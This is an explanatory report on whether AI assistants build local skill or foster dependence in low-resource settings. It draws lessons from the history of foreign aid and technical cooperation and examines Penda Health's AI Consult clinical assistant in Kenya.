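# Whether AI assistants build local skill or create dependence in low-resource settings

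## What dependence and capability mean, and how to measure them

An AI assistant is a system built on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. It answers questions, checks a person's work or tutors. Governments, charities and companies are giving these assistants to people in low-resource settings, where trained staff, money, equipment or connectivity are well below what is needed. A nurse can describe a feverish child and get a list of likely causes. A teacher can ask for a lesson plan, and a farmer can ask why the maize is turning yellow.

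AI assistants could improve care, teaching and farming where there are few experts. But people who rely on them may learn less or forget what they knew, and their clinics and ministries may come to depend on companies abroad.

Dependence covers at least three situations. A health worker may be unable to manage without the assistant. A profession may stop training people who could manage without it. A country may rely on an outside supplier that can change the price, terms, quality or availability of the service. Each can occur without the others. A clinic's staff could grow more skilled every year using a model that a foreign company may switch off at any time. Nurses could also forget how to examine a chest in a country that owns all its computers and models. Capability building can likewise mean that people do better on their own, or that local institutions grow more able to run, adapt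 and replace the system.

### The users and the experts they lack

Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and see patients without a doctor present, provide much of Kenya's primary care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, attributes this to a shortage of doctors. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Community health workers, who serve a local population, have less training than a nurse or doctor. The users of AI assistants in schools are teachers and pupils, while those in farming are farmers and the extension agents, often government employees, who advise them.

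The World Health Organization (WHO) counts more than 70 million health workers worldwide and projects a shortage of 11 million by 2030 (*Health workforce strategy & global governance processes*). WHO reports that Africa has 46% of the health workers it needs and will be 5.85 million short in 2030 (*Africa’s health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify*, 2026). The same report estimates that health workers diagnose about 62% of cases correctly and treat 40% of those appropriately, so roughly one case in four gets both a correct diagnosis and appropriate treatment.

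Schools are also short of teachers. Teacher Task Force and UNESCO's *Global Report on Teachers* projects a shortage of 44 million primary and secondary teachers by 2030, with 15 million more needed in sub-Saharan Africa. Estimates for farm advisers are rougher. In Nigeria, Trust Radio's *1 extension worker for 6,466 farmers worrisome* reports one extension worker per 6,466 farm families in 2025, while AIT's *Lack Of Extension Services Stunts Agriculture Development, Food Security In Nigeria* (2026) reports one per 10,000 farmers. At these ratios, an agent who made ten visits every working day would need between two and a half and four years to see everyone once.

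About 943,000 trained health workers in Africa had no job in 2024, by WHO's estimate, even though clinics were understaffed. Part of the shortage is therefore due to a lack of money for salaries. WHO estimates that closing the gap would take about four dollars more in spending per person per year.

### Help now and skill later

The case for providing the assistant first and addressing skill later is strong. At a rural clinic, the alternative to a clinical officer with an assistant is a clinical officer with nobody to call, not a specialist. If the assistant catches a pneumonia that the officer would have missed, it saves a child whom later improvement in the officer's judgement could not bring back. Training more people is slow. WHO's *African countries commit to train and retain 3 million more health workers* (2026) reports that Africa's health ministers have committed to reaching that number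 by 2035.

In *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, the economist Daniel Björkegren writes that low- and middle-income countries employ fewer than 10% of their workers in skilled knowledge work, compared with 41% in high-income countries. Advocates in rich countries want AI to support professionals, not replace them. Björkegren suggests that where there are hardly any professionals to support, the more urgent question may be how to provide the service at all. On this view, protecting a skill matters most where many people already have it. He also suggests that full automation could help less educated workers by letting them hand over whole tasks.

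The argument only works where advice is what's scarce, and often it isn't. The blog Under Development grants that making a scarce radiologist more productive can matter a great deal for human welfare, but points out that flagging a tumour changes little where chemotherapy drugs are unaffordable and radiotherapy machines are rare. A midwife who spots a dangerous pregnancy still needs a surgeon, blood and electricity within reach. And if a ministry could hire some of the 943,000 trained people but buys a cheap assistant instead, the assistant is making up for a lack of budget rather than a shortage of experts.

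The opposing argument starts from the fact that clinicians' daily work is also practice. In *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Greengrass (2026) describes each patient encounter as a chance for clinicians to exercise their reasoning, and notes that the effort that makes learning unpleasant often also makes it last. If the assistant supplies the diagnosis, the clinician may learn nothing from the encounter, even if the patient does well.

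Medical educators distinguish three ways this can go wrong, a scheme that Greengrass credits to a 2025 *Lancet* article by Berzin and Topol:

- **Deskilling** is the loss of a skill a person once had.
- **Never-skilling** is the failure to acquire a skill because the assistant did the work through which people learn it.
- **Mis-skilling** is the acquisition of a wrong skill, as when a trainee absorbs the assistant's errors and repeats them unaided.

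Never-skilling is the most serious of these for many users in low-resource settings, such as pupils and new community health workers, because they are still learning. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, warns that a student who has AI produce the diagnoses and treatment plans can look fluent while lacking the knowledge to treat a patient alone. Greengrass predicts that a clinician who has lost a skill should relearn it quickly, while one who never formed it should have no such head start, though nobody has yet tested this in AI-supported practice. He also suggests that people probably ask for the most help with unfamiliar cases, which have the most to teach them.

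Seniority offers only partial protection, because a doctor with thirty years' experience is still a novice at treating a disease she has never seen. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *AI as Teammate* that skill should be judged task by task rather than by stage of training, so the same trainee might sensibly delegate one task and be harmed by delegating another.

The evidence so far is thin. Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, reports that few data exist and that studies often seem to contradict each other. On the loss of established skills, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds one contested observational study of colonoscopy, the precedent of aviation, and a set of small or correlational findings. The argument from learning applies only to assistants that substitute for the learner's own work. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026),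 in *Designing Against Deskilling*, stress that handing work to a tool is harmful only if it is the work the task is meant to teach. A learner who asks how to approach a fraction problem still gets the practice, while one who asks for the answer does not. An assistant can also provide scaffolding, meaning hints and questions that let a learner do the work and are withdrawn as the learner improves.

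Much of the disagreement is about what the person would have learned without the assistant. A clinical officer who never finds out which diagnoses were wrong may not improve much with practice, in which case the assistant can displace little learning. A trainee who works beside a good supervisor has far more learning to lose. So the scarcity of experts makes an assistant's help more valuable now and may also reduce how much skill people lose by relying on it, though that needs to be measured.

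### The skill effect

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with the assistant available, and unassisted performance is how well the same person does it without the assistant. Most evaluations of AI tools report only assisted performance, which cannot show what anyone has learned. Measuring learning requires a third quantity, the skill effect, which is people's unassisted performance after a period of using the assistant minus that of comparable people who never had it.

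An invented example shows why the comparison group matters. A health worker handles 60 of every 100 cases correctly alone and 75 with the assistant. After a year with the assistant, she takes a test without it. A colleague who also began at 60 but never had the assistant has reached 63 through ordinary practice. Here are three possible results for the health worker.

| Score alone after a year | Change since the start | Skill effect |
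|---|---|---|
| 66 | +6 | +3 |
| 60 | 0 | −3 |
| 52 | −8 | −11 |

The health worker in the middle row missed the three points that her colleague gained from a year of ordinary work. This is never-skilling on a small scale. Her own scores don't show it, because she scores exactly what she scored a year ago, and a careless evaluator who compared only her before and after scores would conclude that the assistant did no harm. In the bottom row, 8 of the 11 missing points are skill the health worker once had (deskilling), and 3 are skill she would have picked up.

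A comparison with a single colleague is unreliable, because he might be brighter or have a better supervisor. Researchers therefore run randomized trials, which assign people to the assistant or to a comparison group by chance, so that any differences between the groups at the start are due to luck. In their Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues randomized 103 clinical officers rather than the patients, because a clinician cannot realistically use an assistant for one patient and forget its advice for the next.

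Three more terms recur in trials of this kind. In an intention-to-treat analysis, researchers count all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the assistant, so that keen users don't bias the result upward. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. Because tests differ in length and difficulty, researchers often state effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores spread. A gain of 0.2 SD would move a typical pupil from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

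In an experiment reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave one group of American adults an assistant for 11 fraction problems, then took it away for three more. Another group did all 14 problems alone. The first group did better while they had the assistant, but then solved only 71% of the final three problems, compared with 77% for the other group. That is a skill effect of −6 percentage points, or −0.20 SD, with a confidence interval from −0.36 to −0.03. The interval barely excludes zero and is consistent with anything from a trivial loss to a fairly serious one.

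An earlier version of the same experiment found more than twice the harm (−0.45 SD). In that version, the researchers dropped participants who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. Weak participants with an assistant could avoid being dropped by copying its answers, so the AI group kept some weak members while similar people were dropped from the comparison group. The effect shrank when the researchers instead screened people with a test before the practice. Both experiments lasted about 15 minutes, so they don't measure the effect of using an assistant for a year in a clinic.

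An assistant's effect on skill seems to depend on how people use it as well as on the assistant itself. In the later experiment, people who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the comparison group. These people chose how to use the assistant, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between them. Maier and colleagues randomly assigned some learners to see messages between problems about how much help they had been requesting and what that meant for their learning. The messages roughly halved the odds that a learner asked for a complete answer and raised the odds of success on the unaided test by about half.

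### When the assistant is there only part of the time

A negative skill effect doesn't necessarily mean patients are worse off, because the health worker usually has the assistant. But a lack of electricity or signal can make the assistant unavailable. *Under Development* notes that about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa lack electricity and that 13% of the region's people live outside any mobile broadband signal.

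Take the invented health worker at her worst, with 52 correct alone, and suppose that the assistant still brings her to 75 and is available for a share *p* of her cases. Her expected score out of 100 is then

75*p* + 52(1 − *p*) = 52 + 23*p*.

Her colleague without the assistant scores 63 whatever happens to the network. She does better than he does when 52 + 23*p* > 63, or when *p* is above about 0.48. So even after a bad loss of skill, an assistant that works slightly more than half the time leaves her patients better off on average than his. If her unassisted score had stayed at 60, the threshold would be 0.20. If it had risen to 66, she would do better than he does at any value of *p*.

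In general, the break-even share is the skill lost relative to the comparison group, divided by the gap between the user's assisted and unassisted scores. This supports the scarcity argument, because a large skill loss can be worth accepting if the assistant is much better than the person and is nearly always available.

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) build a formal model on the same basis in *Managing the Human Fallback*. They separate an AI system's capability (how good its output is when it works, the 75 in the example) from its reliability (how often it works, the *p*). An employer in the model decides how much work to give to a person who is worse at it than the machine. This reduces output today but builds skill for when the machine fails. Greater reliability makes failures rarer, which weakens the reason for practice, but it also changes the chances to learn, and the employer's best investment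 in the worker can peak at a middling level of reliability. A clinic whose connection goes from working 50% of the time to 90% might reasonably stop unaided practice, and then find its staff much weaker during the 10% of the time when the connection is down.

The calculation understates the harm of losing skill because it holds the assisted score at 75 while the user's own skill falls. Part of the 75 presumably came from a person catching the assistant's mistakes, and someone who scores 52 alone will catch fewer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, makes this worse. Tsim and colleagues cite research in which people who relied more on AI became worse at spotting its errors but no less confident. If the assisted score fell to 68, also an invented figure, the break-even share would rise from 0.48 to about 0.69.

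An average also doesn't show when failures happen. Over ten years, an assistant that fails one day in ten and one that works for nine years and then disappears both have a *p* of 0.9. In the second case, every health worker in the country drops to 52 at once, so there is no skilled colleague left to ask.

### Newcomers and suppliers

The calculation also leaves out the next generation. A health worker who scores 63 can teach a trainee more than one who scores 52, but the benefit to the trainee's future patients isn't counted. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models this passing on of skill across a whole economy. Novices acquire tacit knowledge, the practical knowledge that people can't write down, by working with experts. Automating entry-level tasks raises output immediately, but it can lower later growth and welfare if it moves novices away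 from the best experts, even when no novice loses a job. Technology that lets more novices work with the best experts has the opposite effect.

Ide's result is theoretical and assumes that novices learn by working beside an expert. An AI assistant might disrupt that apprenticeship in a district hospital where trainees now ask a phone instead of the senior clinical officer, but not in a village health post that has no nurse to learn from. Staff turnover makes the training problem harder because employers may lose workers they paid to train. WHO reports that nearly 46% of Africa's health workers say they intend to migrate. For training schools, Quinn recommends that students show they can reason without AI before they use it under guidance. He warns that a school may itself produce never-skilled graduates if it lets students advance on performance they can reach only with AI.

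A country's reliance on a supplier needs a separate measurement, because no test of health workers can detect it. Measuring it means finding out who owns the model and the computers, what the contract allows, and how long a switch would take. The United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power needed to develop and deploy the most advanced AI, and own all fifty of the top-ranked models, according to Under Development. Björkegren recommends having several suppliers of both models and data centres, which lowers prices and the risk of lock-in. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers, remove the risk that a company withdraws access, though somebody local still has to pay for the machines and know how to run them.

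Using foreign technology need not lead to supplier dependence, or to aid dependence, in which a state cannot perform core functions without foreign aid. In *Technology for Development*, Björkegren and Blumenstock (2023) describe how Togo's government found its poorest citizens during the pandemic with software first designed to target online advertising. Officials worked with outside researchers and charities, adapted the system to local definitions of poverty after tens of thousands of interviews, and planned from the start to phase it out. An assistant for daily use in clinics has no such end date, so the nearest equivalent to a planned phase-out would be a rehearsal in which local staff move the service to another model and keep it running.

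## What foreign aid's record shows about dependence

Foreign aid is the longest record of what happens when outsiders supply money and expertise that a country lacks, and people have worried about dependence for almost as long as aid has existed. In *Foreign Aid, Institutions, and Governance in Sub-Saharan Africa*, Bräutigam and Knack (2004) quote a US official who complained during the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe after the Second World War, that the recipients were giving too little attention to self-help. Europe soon stopped needing the money, but the record elsewhere is mixed. *Aid Dependence Reconsidered* (Azam, Devarajan and O'Connell, 1999) puts Marshall Plan aid at 2 to 3% of the recipients' national income. The median sub-Saharan country in its data received 3% in the 1960s and 15% in the 1990s, while aid to the fastest-growing Asian economies fell from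 about 1% to almost nothing.

### Dependent on aid for what?

Economists don't agree on what aid dependence is. In *Aid dependence*, Lensink and White (1999) found that writers used the term for five things: getting a lot of aid, getting more than a country can use, getting aid that achieves nothing, getting aid that creates a need for more aid, and letting donors run policy. Under their own, neutral definition, a country depends on aid if, for the foreseeable future, it won't reach some stated objective without aid.

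Lensink and White illustrate their definition of dependence with two cases that a reader suggested. In one, Tanzania's aid doubled from 20% to 40% over twenty years while growth averaged about zero. In the other, a student lives on money from his parents while he perfects his PhD. Only the student is dependent on their definition, because his money is achieving something, whereas Tanzania's aid was ineffective. When they applied the definition to real countries, they found that very few were dependent.

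That is an odd definition of dependence, but it forces people to say what the aid is for. Bräutigam and Knack use the word as most critics do, to describe a government that can't do its basic work without foreign money and expertise. Tanzania could be dependent in this sense even if its economy never grew, because its clinics might close without the aid.

Researchers can't directly observe what a government would be unable to do without aid, so they measure how much aid it gets. Bräutigam and Knack use aid as a share of national income and of government spending. In 1999, aid was equivalent to 99% of government spending in Rwanda, 89% in Malawi, 62% in Tanzania and 30% in Ghana. These ratios measure how exposed a government is to a cut in aid, but they are weak evidence of what it can do. Two ministries with the same ratio could differ in whether their staff can draw up a budget. The accounts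 are also poor. A lot of aid never passes through the government's books, which is how aid to Burkina Faso could average 103% of government spending.

Lensink and White also ask whether a country can have too much aid. They draw an "aid Laffer curve", an upside-down U in which extra aid helps at first, then helps less, and eventually does harm. Their preliminary estimates put the turning point at between 40% and 60% of GDP, though they cite another proposal for a ceiling of only 10%. The curve isn't much use for setting a limit when the estimates vary this widely, but it is useful for illustrating how a government might benefit from some outside help and be worse off with more.

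### Taxes and the chance to learn

The most developed argument about how aid creates a need for more aid concerns taxation. Governments learn to tax by registering businesses, training inspectors and finding out how people evade. If donors fill the gap in the budget, the government collects less tax and learns less about collecting it, so next year's gap may be bigger.

Azam and colleagues model this by treating a government's tax experience as all the revenue it has ever collected, with older years counting for less as skills and knowledge fade. Experience *R* changes at the rate *r* − *αR*, where *r* is the tax collected and *α* is the rate of forgetting. Experience makes taxation less costly to the economy, so a more experienced government chooses to tax more. Aid pays for the rest of its spending.

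In an example with invented numbers, two governments each spend 100 a year and lose 16% of their experience annually. Officials and donors choose whatever is cheapest that year, ignoring the effect on learning. With convenient values for the model's other parameters, the percentage of the budget that aid pays for is 10,000 divided by experience.

| | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Experience at the start | 133 | 118 |
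| Aid needed that year | 75 | 85 |
| Tax collected, which adds to experience | 25 | 15 |
| Experience forgotten | 21 | 19 |
| Net change in experience | +4 | −4 |
| Where aid ends up | 20 | 100 |

Governments A and B differ only in that they start on opposite sides of a tipping point at 80. Government A learns slightly faster than it forgets, so its taxes rise, which gives it more practice, until aid pays for only a fifth of its budget. Government B forgets slightly faster than it learns, and its reliance on aid grows until aid pays for the whole budget.

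Azam and colleagues conclude that donors should treat equally poor countries differently if their institutions differ in strength, and that cutting aid now can improve a country's chances of managing without it later. The cut hurts at first because the government has to raise taxes before it has become better at raising them. In the model, government spending is the same whether aid ends up high or low, so all the gains from reaching the low-aid outcome go to the donor, who saves money. The recipient has a reason to want strong institutions only if aid has some drawback for it or the donor might cut the aid off.

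Taxation may also make governments more accountable, because taxpayers have a reason to ask how their money is spent and a government that depends on them has to take the question seriously. Bräutigam and Knack argue that with aid, ministers discuss spending with donors instead. Tanzania's 1996–97 budget left out 70% of donor financing, so citizens could not have learned from it what the state was spending.

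### Does aid really reduce taxes and weaken governments?

Bräutigam and Knack tested whether aid weakens governance, using data from 32 African countries between 1982 and 1997. They measured governance with an 18-point rating of corruption, bureaucratic quality and the rule of law that a commercial service sells to investors. Ratings tended to fall further or rise less in countries that received more aid, after accounting for initial rating, population growth, income growth and political violence.

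Donors may have been sending more money to countries that were already in decline. To account for this possibility, Bräutigam and Knack looked only at the part of aid they could predict from other characteristics, such as a country's population and which European power had colonized it. On this estimate, extra aid worth 12% of national income lowers the rating by about one point, a noticeable but not enormous effect. The effect was clear for the 1980s, but the estimate for 1990–97 was smaller and indistinguishable from zero.

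Their tax result is less reliable. Across 24 countries, each extra percentage point of aid as a share of national income was associated with a fall of about a third of a point in tax revenue as a share of GDP. But in the data, Sudan's tax revenue falls from 81% of GDP to 6.8%, and the 81% is almost certainly an error. Leaving Sudan out shrinks the average fall in tax revenue across the sample from 4.3 points to about 1.2. An outlier that extreme can strongly affect a regression with only 24 countries.

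Later studies disagree about how aid affects taxation. In *Foreign Aid and Domestic Taxation*, Clist (2016) finds that aid modestly increases tax revenue and attributes earlier negative findings partly to datasets that mixed incompatible sources. One influential result disappeared when researchers added newer data, and Clist could not replicate another. Albers, Jerven and Suesse (2022), however, built a new dataset covering 46 African polities from 1900 to 2015 and found that foreign aid reduces a state's capacity to raise revenue. The two studies use different data and cover different periods, so both could be right about the years they study. Lensink and White had already warned that most evidence of harm came from flawed cross-country comparisons, while closer studies of single countries usually found some benefits as well.

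The tax mechanism is plausible, but nobody has shown that it operates everywhere. *Aid Dependence and Governance* (2000) qualifies the whole argument in a similar way, noting that large amounts of aid create bad incentives for governments and donors, who don't always act on them. Bräutigam and Knack think many African countries need more aid, delivered differently. In *An Aid-Institutions Paradox?* (2006), Moss, Pettersson and van de Walle suggest funding things that would probably avoid the problem, such as disease eradication, peacekeeping and debt relief.

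### Where the good staff go

Aid can also weaken a ministry by taking up its staff's time. Each project needs someone to oversee it, write reports and meet the donor's visiting teams. Bräutigam and Knack report that senior officials in Ghana spent as much as 44 weeks a year on donors' supervision missions. One donor study recommended that a country cut its 800 aid projects to 300 or 400, but three years later the country had 2,000.

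Donors also hire staff away from the governments they are trying to help. An agricultural project in Kenya hired seven economists from the civil service at $3,000 to $6,000 a month, when the government paid about $250. The project presumably got good economists, but the ministry lost them, and their former colleagues learned how much more donors paid.

Many donors then concluded that the ministry was too weak to run projects and set up separate units to run them. In Mali, most donors did this between 1985 and 1995. This is understandable for any one donor, since a separate unit is more likely to finish on time. But officials learn to run projects by running them, and the separate units took that work away. The evidence comes from cases rather than controlled comparisons, so it shows how a ministry could lose capacity but not how much the average ministry lost.

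### Advisers who do the work

Technical cooperation is the part of aid meant to transfer skills. *Capacity for Development* (Fukuda-Parr, Lopes and Malik, 2002) reports that donors spent $14.3 billion on it in 1999, almost double the sum in 1969. For decades the standard method was to pair a foreign expert with a local counterpart. The expert would do the job, the counterpart would learn it by working alongside, and eventually the expert would go home.

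In the early 1990s the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) reviewed the results with more than 30 African governments. Elliot Berg's 1993 book with UNDP, *Rethinking Technical Cooperation*, reported the findings. As Fukuda-Parr and colleagues summarize it, the experts generally got the job done but were much worse at strengthening local institutions. They were also expensive and often increased reliance on foreign experts.

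Norad's *Technical Cooperation in Transition*, a review for the Norwegian aid agency, sets out Berg's explanation and adds some of its own. Experts had the power in their relationship with local counterparts and an interest in extending their own contracts. Evaluations found that local people often didn't replace them even where they could have. Counterparts worked for low pay in badly run offices, took other work to make ends meet, and often left. The recipient government usually got the expert free, in a package with equipment and training that it had to accept or refuse as a whole. Since it couldn't spend the money on something else, it had little reason to ask whether the expert was worth having.

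Dependence can develop without anyone behaving badly. For example, an adviser may have a budget due on Friday and a counterpart who has never prepared one. Teaching the counterpart might take three weeks, while the adviser can prepare the budget alone in two days, and the donor will notice if it is late. She sensibly does it herself and faces the same choice next year.

Donors could also miss the problem because their projects were succeeding by the donors' own measures. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues report that the share of UNDP projects rated effective rose from 35% in 1992–98 to 60% in 1999–2000, and that the share of World Bank projects rated satisfactory rose from 72% to 81% during the 1990s. They still found the overall effect on national capacity worrying. Project ratings, like most evaluations of AI tools, usually measure how well things went while the help was there.

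Berg proposed four replacements for the expert-counterpart model. Donors could openly send people to fill vacancies as regular ministry staff, with a plan to replace them and train their successors. They could send coaches on short visits and leave the work in between to local staff. They could hire local consultants. Or they could pair an institution, such as a statistical office, with its equivalent abroad, which is called twinning. Norad points out that twinning can bring back the old problems, since the foreign institution may also want the relationship to continue. It suggests judging such partnerships by whether they reduce dependence on aid.

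Berg objected in particular to gap-filling that donors presented as advice. If a hospital has no anaesthetist, a foreign one is useful, and the hospital should say that she is there to fill a gap. The problem starts when everyone calls her a trainer but she has no trainees, and the hospital counts her six years of operations as capacity building.

### Where outside help worked better

Technical cooperation sometimes succeeded, and it covers very different kinds of work. Muscat (1986), in *Aid-effectiveness*, lists feasibility studies, engineering design, research, fellowships and institution-building among its forms. Norad found that experts had sometimes done well on engineering work but had mostly done poorly at improving an institution's administration. One possible reason is that it is easier to see whether a bridge or an irrigation pump works than whether a personnel department does,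 so a trainee can still learn from the pump after the expert leaves.

Some governments also used aid much better than others. Bräutigam and Knack name South Korea, Taiwan and Botswana as places that used high levels of aid to improve their civil services, and they credit Botswana and Mauritius with using foreign advisers effectively. These governments had clear plans of their own and might have built good institutions without aid, so their success is encouraging but is poor evidence that aid was responsible.

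### Institutions that only look capable

*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2013) offers a different account of why so much training and reform produces so little. Donors and international bodies reward governments for adopting the institutions of capable states, such as an anti-corruption commission, a modern procurement law or a medium-term budget framework. Copying a law is much easier than acquiring the ability to enforce it. A government can therefore gain money and legitimacy by looking like a capable state while its officials work as before. The paper calls this isomorphic mimicry, after animals that survive by resembling a more dangerous species.

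Their other idea is premature load bearing, which means giving a new organization hard tasks before it can perform them. The organization may then fail at all its tasks, and staff learn to fake compliance. Suppose a new tax office could manage a flat fee on shops, but reformers give it an income tax with dozens of exemptions. Inspectors can't apply the rules, so they negotiate privately with each shopkeeper, and soon the office can't be trusted even with the flat fee. The result is a capability trap, in which reforms continue but ability doesn't improve.

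Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock recommend starting from a problem that local people want to solve, trying small changes, and learning from the results. Their diagnosis fits Berg's findings well, but it is hard to test because a young institution that is learning slowly looks much like one that is only pretending. Telling them apart requires checking performance on the actual task several times over some years, and donors who want a new law by the end of the financial year rarely wait that long.

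### Does help make people stop trying?

Many people believe that aid makes its recipients lazy. This is a claim about households, and the evidence for it is weak.

Awudu Abdulai, Christopher Barrett and John Hoddinott studied whether food aid discourages work and production in *Does Food Aid Really Have Disincentive Effects?* (2005). In survey data from rural Ethiopia, a simple comparison suggested that households receiving food aid worked and produced less than others. But people who receive aid already differ from those who don't. They may be older or have less land, for instance, and would farm less even without aid. Once the researchers accounted for such differences, the apparent harm largely disappeared. They also didn't find that aid discouraged food production across sub-Saharan countries. The data are observational, so hidden differences between households could remain, but the study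 shows how easily a careless comparison could have led people to believe that food aid discourages work.

The evidence on cash is stronger because it comes from randomized trials. *Debunking the Stereotype of the Lazy Welfare Recipient* (Banerjee, Hanna, Kreindler and Olken, 2017) reanalysed seven trials of government cash transfer programmes in six developing countries and found no systematic evidence that the transfers made people work less.

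This is strong evidence against the idea that receiving help is corrupting in itself, but much weaker evidence against Berg or Azam. A mother who receives cash still has to run her farm, and may be able to buy better seed for it, whereas an official stops writing the budget when an adviser does it instead. Any danger lies in help that takes over the work people would have learned from, which food and cash usually don't do.

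### The American withdrawal of 2025

In January 2025 the US government paused nearly all its foreign aid. On 10 March the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced that the government was cancelling 83% of the programmes of USAID, the main American aid agency. The agency stopped running aid programmes on 1 July. Countries that had expected to take over services gradually, if at all, had to decide within weeks what they could keep.

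The cuts also reduced the information available to poor countries. They ended US support for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which many of these countries rely on to measure child mortality, and took the Famine Early Warning Systems Network offline for months. Some governments responded with their own money. Nigeria's parliament added about $200 million to the 2025 health budget, and South Africa's treasury released 753 million rand for health services, mainly to protect the HIV programme. South Africa was in a better position than most because it already paid for most of that programme itself. However, budget allocations don't guarantee that clinics will operate, and the money may take a long time to reach nurses.

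The best-known estimate of the cuts' effect is a forecast of more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet*, estimated how mortality had varied with USAID funding in 133 countries and territories over two decades, then projected what would happen if the cuts continued. The projection depends on how much of the lost support other donors and governments replace. Checking it will require good mortality data, which will be harder to get without the surveys.

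The withdrawal is an informative test of dependence, but a count of lost services doesn't distinguish missing money from missing expertise. Suppose that an HIV clinic closed in March 2025. It may have closed because nobody could pay the nurses, in which case the country still has trained nurses and could reopen the clinic with money. The drugs may have stopped arriving because an American contractor had run the supply chain and no local official knew how. Or the doctors may have worked for a foreign charity that left. Only the second and third cases involve missing expertise, which takes years to replace.

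The cuts also make the awkward result in Azam and colleagues' model more relevant in practice. A government that cares only about its budget has little reason to become good at taxing while aid seems permanent. A real chance of losing the aid gives it a reason to learn, although waiting until the money stops would mean starting very late.

### What carries over to AI assistants

The clearest lesson for AI comes from Berg's distinction between filling a gap and coaching. An assistant that writes the diagnosis fills a gap, as a foreign anaesthetist does, while one that comments only after the clinical officer has made a diagnosis is closer to a visiting coach. Both can be worth having, but a ministry that buys the first kind shouldn't count it as training.

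The tipping point in the tax model may also apply to AI assistants, though nobody has tested this. A clinician who already knows a lot may use the assistant occasionally and keep improving with practice, while a weaker colleague may rely on it for nearly every case, get little practice and fall further behind. If so, the average effect would hide that one group was improving and the other declining, so a trial should report results separately for clinicians who started strong and those who started weak.

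AI assistants make isomorphic mimicry easier, where an institution copies the appearance of a working one without doing the work. A language model can write a convincing national health strategy in minutes, or make a clinic's patient notes look thorough whether or not anybody examined the patient. Assistants also create a risk of premature load bearing, where an institution is given tasks before it can handle them. A ministry might see that community health workers with an assistant can handle complicated pregnancies, assign them that work, and then find that they can't do it when the network is down.

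AI advice is much cheaper than advice from foreign experts. Bräutigam and Knack report that foreign technical assistants in Tanzania at one point cost $200 million in salaries, while the government's entire wage bill was $100 million. An AI assistant costs cents per use and can be available in every health post that has a phone and a signal. It doesn't need housing or a local counterpart, and it doesn't draw economists away from the civil service, although the project that installs it may well hire the ministry's few good programmers. The tax and accountability arguments mostly don't apply unless a donor pays for the whole system, because cheap advice isn't a substitute for public revenue.

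Dependence on AI assistants could also spread more widely than dependence on foreign experts, because assistants cost much less. Foreign experts were so expensive that most district hospitals never had one, and most officials had to keep doing their own work. An assistant could reach nearly everyone in a profession at once, including the trainees who most need the practice.

The supplier can also change or withdraw the assistant everywhere at once, whereas advisers usually leave one at a time, on dates set in their contracts. The nearest precedent is the US aid freeze of 2025, but other donors' advisers kept working through it.

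## Kenya: an assistant that checks clinical officers' work

Penda Health, which runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, has an AI assistant called AI Consult. A clinical officer writes down her findings and decisions, and AI Consult then comments on them, much like the visiting coach that Elliot Berg recommended to aid donors. If any design builds skill, this one should have a good chance, because the clinician does her own thinking first.

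Penda is better equipped than most Kenyan clinics. It has its own laboratories and pharmacies, its staff get regular training and audits, and they have kept patient records on a cloud-based system since 2017. Even so, its clinical officers make many mistakes. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 and found a safety concern in the clinician's initial notes for 37% of them, most often an unsuitable medicine.

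### Reminders, then a button

Penda's first software for reducing such mistakes, introduced in 2019–20, used no AI. It used decision trees built into the record system to give clinicians fixed reminders about some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from 40%, the national baseline, to over 90% within a year. Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time, so the reminders can't explain all of the rise. They also covered only conditions for which someone had written a decision tree.

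In February 2024 Penda added the first version of AI Consult, a button that clinicians could press during a visit to send the patient's record, without the name, to a model made by the American company OpenAI. Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026, *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*).

Clinicians could choose what kind of answer they wanted. In 61% of requests, they chose a short summary of what to do. Only 15% of requests were for the longest kind, which explained the case in depth and usually included a teaching point. This is understandable in a busy clinic, but it suggests that clinicians may not choose to be taught when teaching takes longer.

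Another problem was that clinicians often didn't press the button when they felt confident. Someone who is confident but wrong is the least likely to ask for advice, despite needing it most. Obong’o and colleagues therefore recommended looking for alternatives to a tool that gives advice only on request.

They also interviewed 42 staff. Eight said AI Consult was useful for learning, and 13 said it saved time they would have spent seeking second opinions. One clinician said they no longer had to walk from room to room to consult a colleague, "which used to happen a lot". But less experienced clinicians presumably learned from better ones through those conversations. In Ide's model, losing this kind of contact is a risk. Obong'o and colleagues didn't study dependence, and they note that there is little research on what happens when a tool like this is withdrawn.

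Many clinicians who did ask for advice then ignored it, changing nothing in 62% of visits in the safety review. Agweyu and colleagues also found harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and report that clinicians followed 58% of it at least in part, compared with 22% of the beneficial advice. The two percentages aren't really comparable, so the gap doesn't necessarily show severe automation bias. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that most were omissions, such as the assistant endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who changed nothing could therefore count as following harmful advice but would count as ignoring good advice.

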